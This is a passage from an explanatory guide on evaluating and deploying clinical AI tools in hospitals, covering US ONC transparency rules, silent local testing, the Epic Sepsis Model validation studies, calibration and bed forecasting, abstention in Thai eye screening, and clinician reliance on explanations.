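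STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations that Joseph Alderman, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Some ask for a description of where a dataset came from, who is missing from it and why, and how staff recorded traits such as ethnicity. The others ask developers to identify groups at risk of harm, test the tool in each group and publish the limits of their findings. Asking why data are missing is especially useful. If a tenth of patients have no recorded ethnicity, mostly because they arrived too ill to answer, leaving them out would make the results for every group look better than they are.

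UK transparency records are written for the public. In each record, a public body briefly describes a tool and gives a longer account of its data, its risks and the part people play in its decisions. Publication is generally voluntary for individual NHS trusts. Another organisation's record can help a buyer find questions to ask, but it won't usually contain the detail needed to choose a threshold.

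### The end of the US source attributes

The United States had the most specific list of required disclosures. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health record software, rewrote its requirements for decision support in a final rule in January 2024. From the start of 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to show users 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its output, and descriptions of its training and test data. The software also had to let users open a plain-language version of the attributes.

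ONC proposed abolishing the list in December 2025 and has now done so in its final rule, HTI-5. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. It also drops the requirement that suppliers manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC retreated on many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34.

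ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, accepts that few clinicians read the information at the bedside but argues that its main readers were always purchasing and safety teams. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

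The reply is persuasive because a night nurse doesn't need a table of training data, but the people choosing a threshold do. Low readership on the ward is not evidence of whether those people would use it. ONC's other argument also leaves a gap. Many tools inside the health record fall outside FDA device law, as the previous section explained. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify any that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The cost-prediction software did not use race, so a search for race as an input would have missed it.

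Hospitals can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. It would also be sensible to save the attributes that suppliers have already published, before anyone removes the pages. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms more easily than a small rural hospital. Commenters cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) feared that suppliers would sell removed features back as premium extras. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, but it is unclear whether ONC will ask for disclosure again.

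### Testing the tool on local patients

Even complete documents describe patients at other hospitals, so the hospital should run the tool silently on its own live data before staff see any output. The tool produces scores during this test, but nobody on the ward sees them and care goes on as usual. The test has six steps.

1. Write down the tool's version, the patients to include, the definition of the outcome and the lowest acceptable result, before anyone looks at the scores.
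2. Run the tool on live data with the output hidden. Old records can give a quick first estimate, but they may contain results and corrections that reached the chart hours after staff would have needed them.
3. Have clinicians who cannot see the scores decide which patients had the condition.
4. Count a flag as a success only if it came early enough to help.
5. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value overall and for each group of patients.
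6. Compare the result with what staff already achieve without the tool.

The third step has to include patients the tool did not flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool raised 135 flags and missed 10 people with the condition. A hospital that reviewed only the flagged charts would find the 40 correct flags but none of the misses, so it could not calculate the tool's sensitivity. Adding a small sample of unflagged patients would not give a reliable estimate either, because 200 charts drawn at random from the 865 unflagged patients would include only about two of the 10 misses.

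The number of ill patients in the test, rather than the total, determines how precisely it can measure the tool's sensitivity. Statisticians often recommend including at least 100 people with the condition. If the tool flags 80 of 100, its true sensitivity is probably between about 71% and 87%. Where 5% of patients have the condition, a test needs about 2,000 patients to include 100 who have it. Breast screening finds perhaps 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so a test there needs about 20,000 women, and a screening service will normally have to start with stored images whose outcomes it already knows.

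Sensitivity is still hard to estimate for small groups of patients. If 10 of the 100 ill patients are on dialysis and the tool flags 8 of them, its true sensitivity for dialysis patients could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The hospital should not report the 80% as if it were as reliable as the overall figure. It can pool results with other hospitals or tell staff that the tool is unproven for these patients.

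### Setting the threshold from the result

The silent run lets the hospital see how each threshold would have affected its staff. The table below shows an invented 30-day run with 2,000 patients, of whom 100 had sepsis. Each check takes ten minutes.

| Threshold | Flags a day | Checking time a day | Patients found | Patients missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3 h 20 min | 90 | 10 | 15% |
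| 6 | 9 | 1 h 30 min | 80 | 20 | 30% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 45 min | 60 | 40 | 44% |

Moving from 8 to 6 finds 20 more patients for 135 more flags, or about seven extra checks per patient. Moving from 6 to 4 finds only 10 more patients for 330 more flags, or 33 extra checks per patient. A hospital with 90 minutes of staff time a day would choose 6. Finding the other 10 patients would take nearly two more hours of checking every day, and the board can use these figures to decide whether to add that time.

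A threshold chosen because it worked well on one set of patients will often do slightly worse on the next, so the hospital should confirm it on a few more weeks of data and file the result. NSW Health recommends a register that holds each tool's version, responsible people, training data, local test results and comparison with current care. Testing should continue after launch, because drift can make the tool perform worse.

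### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had published a large test of it. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Agyei lists both the model and the cost-prediction software among the documented cases in which responsibility for a clinical tool was unclear.

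Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores, which it recalculated every 15 minutes, with whether patients met a definition of sepsis based on national surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes. They counted only scores from before sepsis began. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

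At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so even if staff received only one alert per patient, they would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the cases) whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, and these are the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

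Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model first, as a hospital should before using it. That is a fair objection to the threshold they used, although 6 was within the range Epic recommended. But a threshold only sets the cutoff in a ranking of patients, and the ranking itself was poor. In pairs of patients where only one developed sepsis, the model gave that patient the higher score just 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%. Changing the threshold could not have closed that gap, though retraining the model on local data might have.

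Other hospitals got different results from the same model. In *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (2023), John Cull and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 86% and a positive predictive value of 34% at a threshold of 5 in a South Carolina health system. A one-step change in the threshold does not easily explain such a large difference. Differences in the patients, the definition of sepsis and the rules for counting a flag may all have contributed, so a hospital has reason to settle those rules before its own test.

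The timing of the flags matters most. Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues reexamined Michigan's records in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order this test when they already suspect a serious infection. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from information that was in the record because doctors already had suspicions.

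An alert can speed up treatment even if doctors could have worked out most of the information themselves. In a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for only some patients. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. A silent test measures how well a model predicts, so it cannot show whether the alerts help patients.

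In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. These changes address the main faults the Michigan studies exposed. The figures above describe the first version, so they can't be used to judge the second. Training on local data gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence for another than it would be with a fixed product. A buyer should ask Epic for results from the second version that exclude scores calculated after doctors began to suspect sepsis, and then run its own silent test.

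### Faults in bed data

A bed management tool depends on records that staff update while doing other work. A nurse who has just discharged one patient and is preparing for another may not update the bed's status for an hour, because she no longer needs the record herself. Until she does, the software uses an outdated status. Varghese lists staffed beds, surgery schedules, readiness for discharge and transport among the inputs a command centre needs, and names the reliability of the source data as one limit on what such centres can do.

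| Fault | What the tool gets wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bed still marked occupied after discharge | Hides a free bed, and makes the hospital look fuller than it is | Compare the screen with the ward at set times |
| Transfer entered late | Shows the patient in the old bed and the new bed as free, so it may offer an occupied bed | Compare porters' records with transfer times |
| Closed bed shown as available | Suggests a bed with no nurse, or one that is out of use | Compare the bed list with the shift's staffing plan |
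| Isolation need missing | Places an infectious patient in a shared room | Compare with the infection control team's list |
| Staff skills missing | Sends a patient to a ward that can't give the care she needs | Ask the charge nurse about a sample of suggestions |

The size of the first fault is easy to estimate because the average number of beds wrongly marked as occupied equals the rate of discharges multiplied by the average delay in recording them. Suppose 40 patients leave a hospital between noon and 6 p.m., and staff record each departure 90 minutes late. That is 6.7 discharges an hour times 1.5 hours, or about 10 empty beds wrongly shown as occupied at any moment in the afternoon. Emergency patients are waiting for beds during those hours, and a better algorithm would not identify any of the 10.

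Late entries also distort what a model learns. If nurses catch up on their records at the end of a shift, the data will show a burst of transfers at 7 p.m., even though the patients moved earlier. The model may then predict that burst and score well against records that were also entered late, even if the ward needs an extra porter at 3 p.m., when the transfers take place.

Hospitals should have the supplier set the tool to treat a blank field as unknown and ask the bed manager to confirm. In the case of the woman with sepsis, the laboratory may not yet know whether she carries a resistant germ. A tool that treats a blank isolation field as "no isolation needed" could suggest a bed in a four-person room. Staffing data need similar care because, as Varghese points out, a nurse trained for one kind of intensive care unit may not be ready to work safely in another. A count of the nurses on duty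 can therefore overstate the number of suitable beds available.

To test the data, someone can print the bed screen at several random times, including a night and a weekend, and walk round the wards each time, marking every difference between the printout and the actual beds. This takes a few hours and requires no statistics. If the screen is wrong about one bed in ten, the hospital should fix its recording before it buys a tool to interpret the records.

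A silent run is also the best chance to measure the accuracy of discharge predictions, because staff can't make a prediction come true if they never see it.

### What patients should be told

Patients can also ask about the tool, if they know it exists. Whether hospitals should tell them is still disputed. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covered a debate on the question between the chief health information officer of the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, the head of the digital care company K Health, and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research.

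Supporters of disclosure argue first that a patient has a right to understand how others make decisions about her. Disclosure also has a practical benefit, because the woman with sepsis can't correct a wrong entry in her record, or ask whether a doctor has checked the score, unless she knows the score exists. A patient who learns of the score only after being harmed may reasonably feel that the hospital hid it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment, which suggests that many would consider this information important.

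Opponents can cite the same survey. If the word "AI" alone makes people uneasy, a notice might lead some to refuse a mammogram that would have found a cancer. Hospitals already use software in laboratory analysers and heart monitors without announcing it, and few people would read another paragraph in a consent form. In an emergency there is no time to discuss the tool with the patient. A notice may also lead a hospital to believe it has dealt with a risk when it has only worried the patient, who cannot test the tool.

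In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu propose deciding case by case whether to tell patients about a tool, based on how much harm it could do and whether the patient could act on the information. This is more useful than a single rule for all software. A woman invited for breast screening has weeks to ask questions, so the invitation should mention the software. A patient with suspected sepsis needs treatment first, and if an alert changed her care, the doctor can explain that later. A forecast of next week's occupancy doesn't affect any particular patient, so a page on the hospital's website is enough. A tool that ranks patients for the last monitored bed can harm someone who has no other way of finding out, so a patient who asks why she waited should get a truthful answer that includes the tool's role.

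Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI to help with diagnosis. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to tell people about high-risk tools listed in Annex III that help make decisions about them. This duty would cover emergency triage software from December 2027, but not mammogram software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Patients would probably expect the reverse, since a mammogram is when they have time to read a notice.

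A useful notice describes what will happen. For breast screening it could read: "A radiologist and a software program will both examine your X-rays. The radiologist decides whether you need more tests. You can ask us how often the software is wrong." The hospital should print the last sentence only if it has done the local test and can answer the question.

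## Showing how certain a prediction is

The software's error rate is an average over everyone it has scored, but staff act on one output at a time, and some outputs deserve more trust than others. A tool can show how certain an output is by giving a probability, such as a 30% chance of admission, or a range, such as 12 to 20 admissions by midnight. It can also withhold a prediction. Any of these can mislead even if the tool is accurate overall, so the hospital should check them separately from accuracy, ideally with the scores it saved from the silent run.

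### Ranking and calibration

Most of the sepsis results in the previous section measured ranking, which is whether an ill patient gets a higher score than a well one. A bed manager also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate, because she adds them up to estimate how many patients will be admitted. Suppose five emergency patients have true admission probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that halved every probability would still rank the patients correctly, but it would predict 1.25 admissions instead of 2.5.

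Predictors with similar accuracy scores can predict very different numbers of admissions, and a bed manager would care more about those numbers than about the scores. In *Man vs. machine* (2020), Lucini, dos Reis and colleagues had an algorithm and four emergency doctors read the first clinical notes of 230 patients at a Brazilian hospital and predict who needed a bed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the algorithm scored 0.80, the novice doctors 0.82 and the experienced doctors 0.76. The differences were not statistically significant, and the paper suggested that the algorithm could work autonomously. The hospital had admitted 110 of the patients. The published error rates imply that the algorithm predicted about 112 admissions and the experienced doctors about 133, partly because the researchers counted any disagreement between two doctors as a predicted admission.

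Developers may train a model on equal numbers of admitted and discharged patients so that it learns more about the rarer outcome, but its probabilities of admission are then too high for a real emergency department. The Clinical Operational Research Unit at University College London (UCL CORU) trains its bed models this way, but *3b. Evaluate group snapshots*, a published guide to its code, includes a step that corrects the probabilities using a separate set of patients. Moving a model to a hospital that admits fewer people can cause the same error.

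A sepsis tool needs calibration if it shows the doctor a percentage, but it can work without calibration if it only raises a flag above a threshold.

### Checking calibration on local patients

To check calibration, an analyst groups past predictions into probability bands and compares the average predicted probability in each band with how often the predicted event occurred. The table shows a hypothetical check on 1,000 emergency patients.

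| Average predicted chance | Patients | Expected admissions | Actual admissions | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 22 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 250 | 75 | 50 | 20% |
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 57 | 38% |
| 70% | 120 | 84 | 70 | 58% |
| 90% | 80 | 72 | 67 | 84% |
| Total | 1,000 | 346 | 266 | 27% |

The actual rate rises from band to band, so the model ranks these patients well. But its probabilities are too high, and a manager who relied on them would plan for 80 more admissions than actually happened. In the bottom band, the gap between the predicted 90% and the actual 84% could be chance, because the band has only 80 patients. The gap between a predicted 30% and an actual 20% among 250 patients is almost certainly not chance.

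Analysts usually correct the probabilities by replacing each one with how often the hospital observed the outcome among patients given that probability, smoothed so that the patients stay in the same order. The analyst then has to repeat the check on later patients, because the corrected probabilities will always fit the data used to produce them.

A good overall result can hide errors that cancel out, such as forecasts that are too high at noon and too low at night. The hospital should therefore check forecasts separately for each shift, specialty and patient group large enough to give a stable result.

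### A bed forecast for five patients

A hospital can use calibrated probabilities to work out how many beds to prepare. The same five patients have 2.5 expected admissions between them. We assume for now that one patient's admission has no bearing on another's.

The average isn't a whole number of beds, and it doesn't show how far the actual number of admissions may be from it. The manager therefore needs the chance of each possible total. The chance that all five patients go home is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.9%. The chance of exactly one admission is the sum of the chances of the five ways it could happen, and software calculates the other totals in the same way.

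| Number | Chance of exactly this many admissions | Chance that this many beds suffice | Chance of a shortfall | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 10.00 |
| 1 | 12.2% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 6.05 |
| 2 | 36.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 36.9% | 86.9% | 13.1% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 12.2% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 100% | 0% | 2.50 |

With two beds, the chance that at least one patient has to wait is 50%, and with three it is 13%. Choosing between them means deciding how bad a shortfall is compared with an empty bed. The last column counts each empty bed as 1 and, by assumption, each patient without a bed as 4.

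Shopkeepers face the same problem with newspapers, which they must order before they know how many they will sell. The newsvendor rule solves it by taking the smallest number of beds $n$ for which

$$P(\text{admissions} \le n) \ge \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_i}$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of one patient without a bed and $c_i$ is the cost of one idle bed. Here the right-hand side is 4/5, or 80%. Two beds suffice only 50% of the time and three suffice 87% of the time, so the rule gives three.

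There is a 50% chance that the hospital will need a third bed, so preparing it saves 4 × 0.5 = 2 on average and wastes 0.5. There is only a 13% chance that it will need a fourth, so preparing that one saves about 0.5 on average and wastes about 0.9.

In this case, managers don't need to know whether a shortfall is really four times as bad, because three beds is the right answer for any ratio above 1 and up to about 6.6. The ratio is still a judgment about patients, and whoever approves the hospital's bed priorities should approve it too.

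Poor calibration causes more harm here than an imprecise ratio. If the manager used the model that halved every probability, the same rule would give two beds, and the chance of a shortfall would appear to be 9% when it was really 50%.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. In the five-patient example, there is a 74% chance that two or three patients will be admitted, and a 98% chance that between one and four will be. Intervals suit counts, dates and lengths of stay. One patient is either admitted or not, so the probability of admission already expresses the uncertainty.

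To test an interval, the hospital counts how often the actual number fell inside it. Over 100 days, an 80% interval should contain the actual number on about 80 days, and a count from 72 to 88 is within ordinary chance. The misses should fall on both sides of the interval. If nearly all of them are above it, the wards will keep running short even though the count looks right. The analyst should also check the width, because an interval of 0 to 100 admissions always contains the actual number but is too wide to be useful.

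The test is harder to apply to small numbers, because there may be no range of whole beds that contains exactly 80% of the probability. UCL CORU deals with this by plotting each actual count against the distribution predicted for that day, with an adjustment for whole numbers. On a three-month test set, the average error in predicting how many patients already in the emergency department would need a bed was 1.5 admissions at 06:00 and 3.1 at 22:00. Unlike the average errors, the plots showed that the 22:00 forecasts were consistently too low, so a manager who relied on them would have prepared too few beds for the night.

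### When admissions are not independent

The five-patient table assumes that admissions are independent, but the same cause often affects several patients in one department. A cautious doctor on the evening shift may admit every borderline case. If a community nursing service closes for the weekend, several patients who could have gone home will need beds.

In the most extreme case, admissions depend only on how strict the doctors are that day. On the strictest day they admit nobody, on a slightly less strict day they admit only the patient with a probability of 0.9, and so on until they admit all five. Each patient's probability is unchanged, and the average number of admissions is still 2.5. With three beds, however, the chance of a shortfall rises from 13% to 30%. Three beds are now enough only 70% of the time, so the newsvendor rule gives four.

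Milder dependence matters less in a group this small. If all five probabilities are 0.1 higher on half the days and 0.1 lower on the other half, three beds are too few 16% of the time, and the rule still gives three. In larger groups, even weak dependence between patients has a big effect. For 100 patients who each have a 30% chance of admission, the standard deviation of the total (its typical distance from the average) is about 4.6 if they are independent. A correlation of just 0.05 between each pair of patients raises it to about 11.

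Dependence between admissions can also narrow the range. If doctors send more borderline patients home when the hospital is full, high totals become rarer than in a calculation that treats admissions as independent.

PyPI's *patientflow*, the public download page for the UCL CORU code, states that the calculation treats patients as independent. A hospital can test this assumption with results it already has. If the individual probabilities are well calibrated but the daily totals fall outside their intervals too often on both sides, a likely explanation is that shared causes affect many patients at once. Dependence between patients would not explain the low forecasts at 22:00, because it changes the spread of the totals but not their average. UCL CORU suspects that this bias enters when the code combines the patients' probabilities, but has not yet found the reason.

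### The University College London Hospitals forecasts

The UCL CORU code developed from a system that researchers built with bed managers at University College London Hospitals (UCLH). *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) described the first version, which emailed bed managers a forecast four times a day. This version worked in four stages.

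1. The software retrieved the record of everyone in the emergency department and gave each patient a probability of admission. It used 12 models, and chose among them by how long the patient had been there. Age and arrival by ambulance counted for most at first, and test results and specialist consultations counted for more later.
2. It adjusted each probability for the chance that the admission would happen within the next four or eight hours.
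3. It combined the patients into a distribution like the one in the five-patient table.
4. It added people who had not arrived yet, based on past arrivals at that time of day and year.

The researchers developed and tested this version on 109,465 visits from before the pandemic. For admissions between 16:00 and midnight, the forecast was wrong by 4.0 admissions on average, or 17%. The hospital's usual method, a six-week average minus the admissions so far that day, was wrong by 6.5, or 32%. The advantage shrank during the pandemic, when the forecast was wrong by 4.2 and the usual method by 4.9.

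Calibration was good for every model except the two for patients who had been in the department for more than eight hours. Few patients stayed that long at the time. A hospital where such waits are common would use those two models for many more of its patients, so it should check them first.

A later version now runs every day at UCLH, according to UCL CORU's *1. Introducing our users*. King reports in *About the notebooks* that the forecast goes out five times a day. Bed managers had commonly assumed that each day's emergency admissions would equal the previous day's. They told the researchers that they wanted total numbers for each specialty, with some indication of uncertainty, and had little use for any one patient's probability.

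The later forecasts need careful labelling because they estimate how many beds the hospital would need assuming the emergency department meets its four-hour targets for admitting or discharging patients. When the department misses those targets, fewer patients reach the wards than the forecast shows, and a manager who didn't know about the assumption might conclude that the forecast was too high and start to discount it.

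The assumption also makes the forecasts impossible to score directly. UCL CORU's *4c. Evaluate predictions of emergency demand* therefore tests the parts separately. It checks how many patients in the department eventually went to each specialty, however long that took, and whether new patients arrived at the predicted rate. Forecasts for surgery were well calibrated, but those for blood disorders and cancer were too low at most times of day, and those for general medical specialties were too low at 22:00 and too high at noon and mid-afternoon. The public data used in these tests are more limited than the live system's data, so the live forecasts may be better.

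None of this shows that patients wait less. King and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the benefits were hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the hospital. According to the download page, the software should not automate bed decisions or influence decisions about individual patients. Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, Sweden, has since piloted the package.

### Requesting beds before the decision to admit

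Emergency departments normally request a ward bed only after a doctor decides to admit the patient. A forecast of admissions would let staff start preparing one sooner. Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, tested this idea in a simulation based on 2019 records from a large emergency department in North Carolina. Every hour, the simulated department used a rule to determine how many more beds to request, without naming who would get them. The rules that Cheng and colleagues designed accounted for each patient's chance of admission, how soon a doctor was likely to decide, and the beds already requested.

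One of these three rules is a version of the newsvendor rule that looks eight hours ahead. It balances boarding patients against empty beds, and penalizes large requests because a sudden batch can overwhelm the staff who prepare the beds. The other two use more complex methods, and one of them learns by trial and error in a simulator. The table compares them with simpler rules.

| Rule | Average boarding time | Average time a prepared bed stands empty |
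|---|---|---|
| Request a bed after the decision to admit | 248 min | 0 |
| Request the expected number of admissions | 96 min | 35 min |
| Request a bed for everyone in the department | 77 min | 357 min |
| The three designed rules, across their settings | 77 to 179 min | 95 min down to 1 min |

The designed rules cut boarding by roughly 30% to 70%, depending on how much idle time the hospital would accept. The newsvendor version generally gave the best balance. Requesting the expected number, shown in the second row, achieved most of the possible reduction, which is a reason for caution about more complicated methods. The expected number was a poor guide in the five-patient example, but there the manager chose only once. A department that decides every hour can correct a low request an hour later.

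These results assume that any admitted patient can take any requested bed. Cheng and colleagues ran another version in which only 70% of admitted patients could use these beds. The average stay in the emergency department still fell by 4% to 14%, compared with 6% to 16% in the main version. But 70% is optimistic for many hospitals. In the health system they worked with, the share of emergency admissions that went to general medicine ranged from 70% at one large non-academic hospital to 16% at an academic hospital with many specialist units. The simulation doesn't show what would happen near 16%, and matching a patient to a particular bed is a separate decision.

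Nobody has tested these rules in a live hospital. Real staff might respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as giving an empty reserved bed to another patient or treating early requests as less urgent. Cheng and colleagues call for controlled studies. A hospital that wants to try the idea could start with one general medical unit and record boarding times and idle beds.

### When the tool declines to answer

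A tool abstains when it gives no result, usually because an input is missing, an image is poor or the patient is unlike those in its training data. Abstaining is safer than guessing if someone else then provides an answer. Suppose 100 people who attend screening have a disease. The tool abstains on 20 of them and flags 72 of the other 80. The supplier can truthfully report a sensitivity of 90% among the people the tool assessed. If the 20 go home without a result, the screening programme has found only 72% of the people with the disease.

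A deployment in Thailand showed how software that declines to make a prediction can burden patients. Emma Beede, Elizabeth Baylor and colleagues at Google described it in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The software screened for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Nurses at 11 clinics had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software was meant to give a result during the visit.

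In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room dark enough for a good photograph. The study's rules required nurses to refer any patient with a rejected image to a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay for the patient. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they could see nothing wrong in the image, and some discouraged patients from taking part.

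Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, the software declines to assess 200 of them, and 5% of people have disease that needs treatment. If the software abstains equally often for ill and well patients, 190 of the 200 would travel without needing treatment. A measure of accuracy would not include any of these journeys. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist looked at the rejected images and the patient's record before anyone had to travel.

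Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the system in a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022). The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91%. Nearly a third of the 7,651 patients were referred because of suspected disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight.

Before using a tool that can abstain, a hospital should measure how often the tool abstains in the rooms and with the cameras that staff will use. It should compare the rates by age and illness, because conditions such as cataracts can make an eye hard to photograph. It also needs to name someone to take over each unanswered case, and to record how long the patient then waits. If the tool abstains too often, better lighting may help more than a new model.

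### Whether confidence and explanations help staff

Suppliers often add an explanation to each output, such as a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that influenced the result. These explanations are meant to help staff spot faulty reasoning and reject the output. Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested whether they do in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read short cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

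Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models. One of these diagnosed heart failure whenever the patient had a high body mass index. Half the participants also saw heat maps. For the biased models, the maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive participant could have noticed that something was wrong.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
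|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped more. The study used written cases, and clinicians at a bedside would have had other evidence but less time.

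In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested whether a different type of explanation would work better. They gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, and others saw a similar image from the training data. When the advice was correct, physicians were 92.8% accurate with the marked area and 85.3% accurate with the similar image. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, so neither explanation enabled most physicians to reject bad advice. The marked area also led them to accept advice faster, whether or not it was right.

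Showing clinicians how confident a tool is has had mixed results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's probabilities. Probabilities close to 0 or 100% improved the radiologists' assessments, but those in the middle made them worse, so there was no gain on average. The uncertain predictions seem to have distracted the radiologists when they should have relied on their own reading. In a small 2025 study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Olya Rezaeian, Alparslan Emrah Bayrak and Onur Asan found that high confidence increased clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the tool too much, while low confidence made them slower and more cautious.

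A confidence display can help with cases that are difficult for the tool, if it is calibrated. It offers little protection against a biased model or a faulty input, because the tool may show high confidence in a wrong answer. This could even strengthen automation bias.

Hospitals can test a confidence display before they rely on it. A safety lead could give 20 nurses ten mock sepsis cases each, three of them with a wrong AI output, and show the display to half of the nurses. The number of wrong outputs each group rejects matters more than whether the nurses like the display. The safety lead should also count the correct outputs each group rejects, since a display that makes nurses doubt everything would also lead them to reject more wrong outputs. With 30 wrong outputs per group, only a large difference would be convincing, but even a small test can show that nearly everyone accepts an obvious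 error.

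## Reviewing screening results

A nurse who examines a patient before she sees the sepsis score can compare the score with her own judgment. If she sees the score first, it may influence what she looks for. A hospital has to decide when reviewers see the output and how many outputs each can check. The best evidence on timing comes from breast screening. Many programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, so researchers can compare new arrangements with that standard.

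### Ways to combine a reader and a tool

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person reads first | The radiologist records a reading and only then sees the AI result | Saves no reading time |
| AI reads first | The AI result is on the screen when the radiologist starts | The result can steer the reading |
| AI as second reader | The AI replaces one of two radiologists, and people discuss any case that either finds suspicious | Only one person looks at most images |
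| AI sorts cases | The AI score determines how many radiologists read an image, or how closely | Cancers with a low score get the least attention |

Inpatient alerts nearly always follow the second arrangement, because the alert is what brings the doctor to the bedside.

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before or after seeing the tool's result matters because a second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Suppose 100 women with breast cancer attend screening. The tool misses 20 of them, and a radiologist working alone misses 25%. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist finds 15 of the tool's 20 misses, and 5 women go undiagnosed. If the tool's reassuring result makes the radiologist less careful, so that she finds only 10 of the 20, then 10 women go undiagnosed.

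### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested the use of AI to sort examinations in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

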